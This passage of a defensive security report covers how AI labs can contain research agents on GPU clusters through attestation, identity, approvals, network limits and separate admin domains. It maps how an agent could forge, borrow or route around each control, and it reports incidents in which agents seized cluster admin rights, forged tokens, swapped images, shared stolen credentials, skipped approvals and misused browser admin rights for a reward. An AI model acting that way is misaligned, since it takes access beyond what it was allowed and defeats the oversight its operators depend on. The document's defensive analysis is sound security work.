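Protection hardly slows the calculations. The slowdown comes from communication, since each command to a GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, and GPUs working on one model have to encrypt what they exchange. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per token, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one, protection made the step only 1.04 times as long. Combining that technique with patches to the serving software brought the overhead on a single GPU below 1%.

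Differences in software may therefore explain much of the gap between the studies, although nobody has repeated the H100 and H200 tests with the same patches. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and wrote some of the changes, so a company using ordinary software shouldn't expect to match their best results.

The example job also has an approved time limit of 21,600 seconds (6 hours). If it would take the full 6 hours without protection, a 3% loss of speed extends it to about 6 hours 11 minutes, and a 14.4% loss extends it to 7 hours. In both cases the cluster would stop the job before it finished, so the requester should measure the slowdown first and ask for enough time.

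NVIDIA also turns off detailed profiling and some precise timers in confidential mode, because they could leak information about protected memory. Engineers who tune training code depend on these tools, so a company would probably need an ordinary pool of machines for development, without access to unreleased weights.

### Tying the evidence to the job

Evidence about a machine doesn't show which job is running on it. To link the two, the company can keep its checkpoints encrypted and give the decryption key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. Among the standard uses of RATS, Birkholz and colleagues list a version of this in which a manufacturer protects a model on its customers' devices.

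In the example, each virtual machine starts from an approved base image. Its start-up software hashes the evaluation program, adds the hash to the measurements, and creates a pair of keys in encrypted memory. It collects the eight GPU reports and asks the processor for a report of its own, with a hash of the public key and the GPU reports in the 64-byte space. A key service, acting as both verifier and relying party, applies this rule:

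```text
release(request):
    require request.nonce is unused and less than a minute old
    require the processor's signature is valid
    require the processor is on the company's list
    require its firmware is recent enough and debugging is off
    require the base image's measurements == expected values
    require the 64 bytes == hash(nonce, public_key, gpu_reports)
    for each of the 8 GPU reports:
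        require a valid signature, the same nonce, expected measurements
    require the program's hash == the hash in the approved request
    require the approved request is still in force
    encrypt the checkpoint's key with public_key and send it
```

Only the virtual machine has the matching private key, so an administrator who intercepts the reply can't decrypt it. Someone who copies the checkpoint from storage gets an encrypted file. A program that reaches the GPUs without an approved request never gets the weights.

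The company can issue the job's workload identity in the same way. After the check, the issuer signs a certificate for `eval/run-4821` that contains this public key. This design requires the SPIRE agent to run inside the confidential virtual machine, where the host's administrator cannot access it.

Encryption keeps out the host but not everyone with permission to enter the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use an ordinary debugging command to open a session inside it as root. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore checks the application separately. A component in the virtual machine's kernel hashes the running application and signs the result, and a key service sends secrets to the application only if the hash matches a policy. EnclaveX also disables the kernel's memory-dumping features. The key service runs in its own protected environment,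 which users can check before they trust it.

EnclaveX, built for TDX and an H200, showed no measurable slowdown beyond that of an ordinary confidential virtual machine. But its design relies on a kernel to protect an application from the kernel's own administrator without the processor's help. For jobs that load unreleased weights, it would be simpler to refuse debugging sessions altogether.

Releasing a key is also hard to undo. If the colleague withdraws the approval an hour into the run, the key service can refuse further requests. But the weights are already in the virtual machine's memory, so someone still has to stop the job.

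### Who sets the expected values

A machine passes if its measurements are on a list of expected values, so whoever writes the list decides which machines pass. Fedorkow and colleagues note that the evidence can show that a known package is running unmodified, but the owner has to decide whether it is the right package. They also warn that insider attacks on source code and build systems are especially hard to spot. If someone adds harmful code before the build, the expected value will match the harmful version.

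Processor and GPU makers supply the values for their own firmware, and the company has to produce the rest. Because research code changes often, the company can split its list in two. A security team maintains the values for the base image (the kernel, drivers and start-up software), which might change once a month. The program's hash comes from each job's signed approval, as in the rule above.

A company also needs to remove old entries from its list of accepted images. If it accepts every monthly base image from the past year, an intruder can choose whichever of the 12 has the most useful security flaw. Accepting only the current image and the previous one is safer, and still leaves time to restart machines on the current image.

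The build system shouldn't add new images to the list automatically, for the same reason that its signature on an image isn't an approval. Agents can propose new values, but someone outside the team that built the image should approve them.

The IETF's RATS group is working on the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, a common format for expected values and endorsements. It was still a draft in early 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Until there is a standard, a company with several hardware suppliers will probably have to convert between formats.

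### What the measurements leave out

A measurement describes a component at the moment the machine loaded it. If the approved evaluation program downloads a script ten minutes later, no report will include the script unless the program or the kernel measures it too. Linux can measure each program as it starts, but this produces a long log whose order varies from run to run, so the verifier has to examine every entry and can't rely on one expected final value.

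Even then, the log records only files, so it won't show that an intruder has taken over a running program in memory through a security flaw, because the hash of the program's file stays the same. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of running programs out of their guide, and describe it as a problem many researchers are still working on.

A more basic difficulty is that an AI agent does not follow a predictable course. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* that, for a program with fixed code and predictable behavior, proving which code is running comes close to proving what it will do. The hardware can confirm that a machine loaded a particular model, agent program and set of tools, but the agent can then do entirely different things depending on the text it reads. In the example, the model under evaluation may write code and run it as part of a test.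 The attestation reports would be identical whether that code solved the test question or searched the machine for credentials.

Hardware attestation is still useful for checking the software itself. For example, start-up software could measure a model's weights before loading them. This would give a firmer basis for comparing the running model with the approved one, a comparison that Nguyen and Husain tested only in simulation.

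### Attacks that need hands on the machine

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the hardware that produces attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues carried out the most recent, TEE.fail, with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. An earlier study had estimated that this kind of attack would cost about $170,000. The attacker has to place a small device between a memory module and its slot and control the machine's operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

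| Attack | Access required | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | A device in a DDR4 memory slot, and control of the host | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | The same | Hardware attestation by Intel SGX, since the attacker obtains a signing key |
| TEE.fail | A device in a DDR5 memory slot, and control of the host's kernel | Hardware attestation by SGX and TDX, secrets inside SEV-SNP virtual machines, and the link to NVIDIA GPUs |

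SGX, Intel's older technology, protects single programs. TEE.fail matters most for AI clusters because it targets DDR5 memory, which recent servers use. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of the signing keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, so installing every patch would not have helped.

Stealing a signing key does more harm than reading one machine's memory, because the thief can then sign reports for any virtual machine on any computer, including one with no protection. Chuang and colleagues did this with real software, and ran GPU work unprotected while passing NVIDIA's check, without having to break the GPU.

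The weakness comes from how server processors encrypt memory, and Intel has told the researchers that an update to the processor's internal code can't change that. Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products' protection. Chuang and colleagues explain that the move to server processors removed the guarantee of detecting tampered or replayed memory, although Asad and Grunseid describe the hardware as detecting both. A company shouldn't rely on that detection against someone with physical access to the memory.

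The risk from TEE.fail depends on who owns the machines. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) proposes using TDX to run sensitive work on other people's computers, whose owners have the access that TEE.fail requires. The risk is much lower for an AI company with its own guarded data centre. Such a company can also accept reports only from processors it has bought and installed, as the rule for the key service does. A key stolen from someone else's processor is then useless against the company, but a key stolen from one of its own would work until somebody noticed and removed that processor from the list of accepted ones. People who administer a server's software should therefore not be able to open the server itself.

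An AI agent can't put a device in a memory slot. It would need a person to do it, knowingly or not.

### Attacks that need only software

Software attacks are closer to what an agent or a remote intruder could do. The published ones generally require administrative control of the host, but confidential virtual machines are supposed to be safe even from a host's administrator. Unmitigated Risk, a practitioner's blog, lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. TDXdown and Heckler targeted TDX in 2024. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which let a host administrator load a malicious update and undermine SEV-SNP virtual machines.

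Researchers disclosed the latest vulnerability, StackWarp, in 2026. It affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and lets the host interfere with how a program runs inside a protected virtual machine. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) lists firmware updates as a necessary part of the defence, alongside turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core.

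Unlike the physical attacks, these flaws have full or partial fixes. The fixes protect a company only if its key service refuses machines running older firmware, which it can do because the processor's report includes the firmware version. A company should be ready to raise the minimum version within days, even if some machines can't run confidential jobs until someone updates them. Because new flaws appear about once a year, it also makes sense to restrict administrative rights on the host as carefully as one would without encryption.

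### Proposals for agents

Several proposals from 2026 would use hardware evidence to identify AI agents as well as machines. Few have gone beyond a design.

| Proposal | What it connects | Built? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnclaveX | An application's hash to the secrets it receives | Yes | Speed, on one H200 |
| Ethical Hyper-Velocity | A protected environment's measurement to an agent's SPIFFE name and token | Not on confidential hardware | Logic only, in a small formal model |
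| Measured tool set | An agent's program, model and tools to one session | No | No |

EnclaveX is the most developed approach, though it treats an agent like any other application. Its published benchmarks measure only speed, and the argument for its security is based on its design.

Sharma's proposal deals more directly with agents. Each agent gets a SPIFFE certificate and, through token exchange, a short-lived token for one class of action. The token is tied to the measurement of the environment that received it, so a program on the host can't reuse it elsewhere. Checking the hardware takes 200 milliseconds or more, too long to do for every action, so the system does it once per period, such as every 60 seconds. A new rule may therefore not take effect until the next period, and in Sharma's hospital example, agents could take about 8,194 actions before then.

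A model checker explored 324 distinct states of the design and found no case in which a forbidden action got through. The model had a single agent, three possible actions and hardware that was assumed to be sound. The target of under a millisecond per decision is an estimate. The system checks only the form of an action, so a harmful action in a permitted form would pass and leave a clean record.

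Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest measuring an agent's tools when a session starts. If the set of tools can't change afterwards, one report could show that the agent has these tools and no others. They call the idea speculative and note that the report's value would depend on how well each tool was reviewed before it was signed, and that harmless tools can be harmful in combination. They also describe the Trusted Agent Platform, a design by Bodea and colleagues that runs several agents in one confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU and records a signed token for every action, but they give no measurements of it.

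Kurtz and Krawiecka's most practical evidence comes from a test by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, in which agents had to authenticate each other before cooperating. In one run, two agents agreed that only one of them would authenticate, although their instructions required both to. The language model had treated the rule as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that ordinary software outside the model must carry out these checks. In the example, the key service would do this, and it would send nothing to an agent whose report was missing, even if the agent explained why.

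## What an agent with engineering permissions could forge, borrow or route around

If an agent could edit the key service's list of expected values, it could make the service accept a hardware report from an altered machine. How well each control works therefore depends on the permissions the agent already has.

The table below covers five levels of permission, and each level includes the ones above it. It applies to a company that has built the controls as recommended so far and has a complete inventory of launch paths, and to an agent that can use its permissions without anyone else's consent. "Borrowed" means that the agent could do unapproved work under a genuine identity, approval or network permission. The table usually leaves out borrowing where the agent could do something worse.

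| The agent may | Workload identity | Agent credentials | Signed specifications | Egress limits | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Guarantee) | The program is the registered one | The named agent acted | A colleague approved this work | Traffic goes only where this work needs it | Only approved software gets the weights |
| Submit jobs | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Also open sessions in the team's running jobs | Borrowed | Borrowed if a job hosts another agent | Borrowed | Borrowed | Borrowed |
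| Also change code and build images | Borrowed | Borrowed if another agent runs the code | Borrowed | Borrowed | Borrowed, or forged if builds set the expected values |
| Also edit admission, network or identity configuration | Forged | Forged | Forged or routed around | Routed around | Borrowed, or forged if the configuration includes the expected values |
| Also administer machines or the issuer | Forged | Forged | Forged or routed around | Routed around | Borrowed, or forged if the agent also runs the verifier |

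### From submitting a job to entering one

Two checks provide most of the protection against an agent that can only submit jobs. The admission check compares the whole specification with what the colleague approved, and the registration entry gives the name `eval/run-4821` only to the approved image. Without them, the agent could use any service account in the namespace with its first job.

Permission to open sessions weakens all five controls. A session runs inside the job, so it can use the job's certificate, checkpoint and permitted destinations. In the example, `agent/coder/session-9034` could enter the evaluation an hour after it starts and run something else on the 64 GPUs. The colleague's approval would still be valid, and the hardware reports wouldn't change, because they describe what the machines loaded at the start. The cluster can record which agent opened the session, but the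 storage and network logs would show only the job's name. If one of the team's jobs hosts another agent, a session in that job could use that agent's token too.

The agent would get only what the colleague had approved, which is one checkpoint, one storage service and the remaining 5 hours. But those 5 hours still amount to 320 GPU-hours, far more than a small rogue deployment needs.

If the company doesn't allow debugging sessions in jobs that load unreleased weights, the example job is as safe from this agent as from one that can only submit jobs. Engineers and agents can still debug the same program with older weights.

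### Code, configuration and machines

An agent with permission to change shared code can also borrow the identities of jobs outside its team. If it edits a library that 300 jobs load each day, the agent's code runs in all 300, each with a genuine identity and approval. The approver signs the hash of whatever the agent wrote, so someone other than the agent has to review the code first.

An agent that writes build steps could also forge a signature if those steps can use the signing key. CNCF points out that build systems hold some of a company's most powerful credentials, including cloud keys and software signing keys. If the build system also adds the hashes of the programs it builds to the list of expected values, the agent's program will pass hardware attestation without anyone having approved it.

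An agent that can edit configuration doesn't need a legitimate job. The registry determines which programs receive a name, the admission settings determine whose approvals count, and the network policy determines where traffic may go. Anyone who can change these without review can forge identities and approvals or exempt a job from the checks. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, whoever configures the external services that check jobs could also use them to read everything the cluster admits and, in some cases, alter it. A firewall run by another team would still stop traffic at the edge of the company's network, provided the agent can't edit its rules through the same configuration.

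A machine's administrator can start programs without going through the control plane, and the issuer's administrator can sign a credential for anyone. Of the five controls, only hardware attestation is designed to withstand a machine's administrator, and it does so only while someone else runs the verifier and maintains the expected values.

### Small permissions with large effects

Roles on a real cluster rarely match these five levels. Administrators may give an agent a permission for convenience without realising how much it allows. The Kubernetes documentation lists several such permissions, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, a guide to Google's managed version of Kubernetes, warns about some of them.

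| Permission | What it amounts to | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Create storage volumes of any type | Access to the machine's own files | Cluster operations |
| Reach the machines' kubelets through the API server | Running commands in every pod on those machines, with no admission check | Cluster operations |
| Request tokens for service accounts | Acting as any of those accounts | The service that issues identities |
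| Create and approve certificate requests for API clients | Certificates in any name, including those of control-plane components | The identity team |
| Create or assign roles without the usual limit | Rights that the holder doesn't have | The identity team |
| Impersonate users | Those users' rights | Administrators, for a limited time |
| Edit namespace labels | Looser security or network rules, where these depend on labels | The policy team |

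Most of these permissions belong near the bottom of the main table, even if the agent's role is called "job submitter". Kubelet access is especially easy to misjudge because even read access lets the agent run commands. An administrator who grants it for monitoring gives the agent control of every job on those machines. Wildcard permissions are also risky because they cover types of object added to the cluster later. A company can automatically check every night whether any research agent's role includes one of these permissions.

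### What each method needs

In the main table, an agent can forge something only if it controls an issuer, a signing key or an expected value. Borrowing an identity requires only access to a legitimate workload, and routing around a check requires a launch or network path that nobody checks.

Suppose `session-9034` tries to run its own copy of the model on the cluster. To forge an approval, it would need engineer 42's signing key or permission to change the list of approvers. To borrow one, it needs only permission to open a session in the approved evaluation, which an engineer might grant so that it can investigate a crash. It could also route around the approval through a worker pool that somebody left running without a login, since access to that pool doesn't depend on any permission in the table. The top level of the table is marked "holds" only on the assumption that the company has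 found and closed every such path.

OpenAI's July incident fits this pattern, but it also shows that agents can gain authority nobody gave them. The agents started with the permissions of an evaluation job and gained full administrative control of a Kubernetes cluster by using flaws they found in the software around them. OpenAI explains that they could forge an administrator token because code running inside the package service could read the service's signing key. A flaw in one shared service therefore gave them control of an issuer. The table covers only permissions that work as intended, so a company should also ask how many levels an agent could move down by exploiting one flaw.

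The incident also shows why an image's name is a weak expected value. An evaluation workload got the package service to store the agents' own program image under the name of a trusted one. Jobs that later requested the trusted image by name could have received the substitute, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A job specification that identified the image by its hash would have exposed the substitution.

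Narrow credentials limited the damage in one part of the intrusion at Hugging Face. An agent obtained a production machine's credentials, which let it read the records of that machine and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Elsewhere, a program's service account could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and an agent used that secret to get administrator-level read access to one cluster. The agents went from running code in a single pod to administrative access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

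### When security policy is code in a repository

Many companies keep admission rules, network policies and registration entries as files in a code repository, and a program applies each change after someone merges it. The repository records who changed which rule and when. But an agent that can merge changes there can in effect reconfigure the cluster, even if it has no rights on the cluster itself.

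Agents that do engineering work will often be able to propose changes to this repository. Before allowing that, a company should find out who can change:

- the rules themselves
- the list of people who must review a change, which may be a file in the same repository
- the automated tests that a change must pass
- the settings of the program that applies changes, including which repository it reads.

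An agent that can change the list of reviewers without anyone's approval can also change the rules, because it can remove the reviewer who would have objected. The list and the program's settings should therefore be kept in a separate repository that research agents can't write to.

Reviewers can also miss the effect of a small edit. In the example, the network policy lets evaluations reach one address, `10.20.0.15/32`. The number after the slash sets how many of the address's 32 bits must match. Changing it to 8 would allow 16,777,216 addresses, possibly the company's whole internal network. A reviewer could easily overlook that edit in a 400-line change, so the review screen should show the number of allowed addresses before and after.

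Reviewing changes one at a time isn't enough either. OpenAI says that gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and recommends using AI agents to continually try to break the most important security properties. After every merge, a company could test whether an evaluation can reach the internet and whether an engineer can approve a job from their own agent. Another team should own these tests, because otherwise an agent could weaken a rule and its test in the same change.

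At Anthropic, an automated system reviews changes to infrastructure code before they merge. This is a useful extra check because the system can read every line, but a person should still approve changes to the rules that restrict agents.

### A separate administrative domain

An administrative domain is a group of systems with its own administrators, logins and process for making changes. A company should put the issuer, the policy, the network controls and the logs in a domain that research engineers and their agents can't change. One reason is a problem Oswal and Cadeddu see with checks inside an agent's own program. The same team changes the agent and the check, in the same deployment and under the same pressure, so one failure can affect both.

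| System | What research staff and agents may do | What only the separate domain may do |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and registry | Request credentials for approved jobs | Change keys, entries and the list of approvers |
| Policy | Propose and test changes | Merge and apply them |
| Network controls | Request a new destination | Change the rules of the gateway and firewall |
| Logs | Add records about their own work | Change what the systems record and how long they keep it |

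The domain also needs its own supporting systems. If research and security staff share a sign-on service, whoever administers it can act as either. A shared build system or cluster causes the same problem. When agents gained control of the Kubernetes cluster at OpenAI, they got access to tokens for the company's secrets manager, for the cloud service that controls access, and for a build platform.

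It is best to separate the logs from the issuer as well. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an operator with access to both the records and the signing function could rewrite past records, but they note that anyone with an earlier copy can detect the change. If another team copies the records every hour, such an operator could secretly alter only those made since the last copy.

Separate logs will become more important as companies rely on them to watch their own agents. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. An agent that could edit those records could hide its actions from any search that relies on them.

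### Approvals, administrator rights and emergencies

A well-meaning agent may skip an approval if it can. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had told it to.

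Requiring a tap on a security key for each approval stops an agent from approving jobs itself, but the tap shows only that a person was present, not what they saw. If an agent controls engineer 42's laptop, the screen could show the 64-GPU evaluation while the security key signs a different job. For jobs that load unreleased weights, the engineer should approve on a separate device with no agent on it, such as a phone, that displays the specification before signing it.

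Administrator rights should also expire. Suppose an administrator needs them for 30 minutes a day. An intruder or agent that takes over the account at a random moment can always use permanent rights, but has only about a 2% chance of finding them active if they are granted just for those 30 minutes.

Agents do use excess rights when they find them. In one of OpenAI's training runs, a task required a social media post to show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrative rights and used them to take full control of the machine and change the time. It received a reward for this, which can reinforce the behaviour. According to CNCF, agents also commonly get excess rights when a company gives them full rights over a cluster "temporarily" to investigate an alert. Such rights should expire automatically, because people may forget to remove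 them.

Some outages can't wait for the usual approval. Emergency access should be available only to a person on call, last for perhaps an hour, and alert people on another team through a system that the person on call can't switch off. Kubernetes has a built-in group whose members bypass every permission check, but it is a poor choice for emergency access because, according to Kubernetes, administrators can't revoke members' access by removing their roles. The company should count how often people use emergency access. If they use it five times a day, colleagues will soon ignore the alerts, and the company should look for the delay in ordinary approvals that causes such frequent use.

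### When two approvals count as one

A second approval is valuable only if it can fail separately from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a harmful change with probability p. On a share c of changes, a common cause makes them reach the same verdict, and on the rest they judge independently. The chance that both miss the change is then

cp + (1 − c)p²

If each reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, two reviewers both miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.25, they both miss 3.25%. If it is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed, and 10% get through.

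Two copies of the same model probably have a high value of c because they had the same training. A change that looks harmless to one will often look harmless to the other, and a hidden instruction in the code could mislead both. They may also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did through an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, one agent published 14 Hugging Face credentials there in July for the others to use. Models from different companies may make more varied mistakes, but a company should measure this before relying on it.

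| Two approvals | Single failure that could produce both | Count as |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same model | A weakness they share, or a hidden instruction that both read | One |
| Engineer 17 and their own agent | A takeover of the engineer's account | One |
| Two engineers who approve through the same machine | An intruder on that machine | One |
| Two engineers who read only an agent's summary | A misleading summary | One |
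| Two engineers who each read the specification on their own device | A fault in the service that supplies the specification | Two, if the devices check the hash |

A model's review can still serve as a filter before a person looks. In preliminary tests, OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on records of the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The company has to be sure that the verdict comes from the reviewing model. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all its internal token traffic. It has already found one extremely rare, harmless fault through these signatures.

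Adding a person to an automated review doesn't always produce two approvals. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If one person can overrule the monitor, the company is relying on that person alone. A second person should confirm any decision to dismiss a serious warning.

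### What separation costs

Companies employ agents partly to maintain the systems that a separate domain locks agents out of. Agents write network rules, repair build systems and install security updates, often while people are asleep. Requiring someone from another team to approve each change prolongs outages and delays security fixes.

Anthropic's security programme has already slowed the company's other work, taking priority even over research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. These changes were for the whole programme, so how much separation alone slowed work is unknown. In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much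 such security would reduce productivity, but its public roadmap doesn't include the result.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action.

The restriction is less of a burden if agents can still do everything except give the final approval, including writing, testing and explaining a change. Suppose agents propose 200 infrastructure changes a day, 10% affect the separate domain, and each of those takes 15 minutes to review. That adds up to 5 hours of reviewing a day, less than one person's full-time work. The delay is a bigger problem than the reviewing time, because a change proposed at 2 a.m. has to wait until a reviewer is awake.

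A company can give an agent narrow permissions for routine maintenance and let it act alone. CNCF's example is an agent that restarts a service and needs permission to view and modify deployments in one namespace. Permission to modify a deployment normally includes permission to change its image and service account, so the agent could start a new program that reads the secrets in that namespace. CNCF is therefore too optimistic when it says that an attacker who controlled the agent couldn't read secrets. An admission check should restrict the agent to the change that triggers a restart.

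Agents that don't submit research jobs can also work inside the separate domain. Oswal and Cadeddu put their control system's own agents through the same identity checks, permission decisions and kill switch as any other agent. These agents have their own set of policies, and the system enforces that boundary at the network connection instead of relying on names. This lets maintenance continue without giving research agents more authority. If both groups use the same model, though, a person should approve changes to the rules that restrict them.

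Emergencies are easier to handle if agents may tighten limits but not loosen them. An agent could revoke a session, block a destination or stop a job at once, but a person would have to approve any loosening. A mistaken block would interrupt work, but people would notice it quickly and could reverse it.

Researchers would probably notice the limit on debugging sessions most, since they debug jobs every day but rarely change firewall rules. Some faults appear only with the newest weights. For those, a second person could approve a single session with a time limit.

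The reviewing load will grow with the agents' output. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Ten times as many infrastructure changes would raise daily review from 5 hours to 50, more than eight people could do at 6 hours each.
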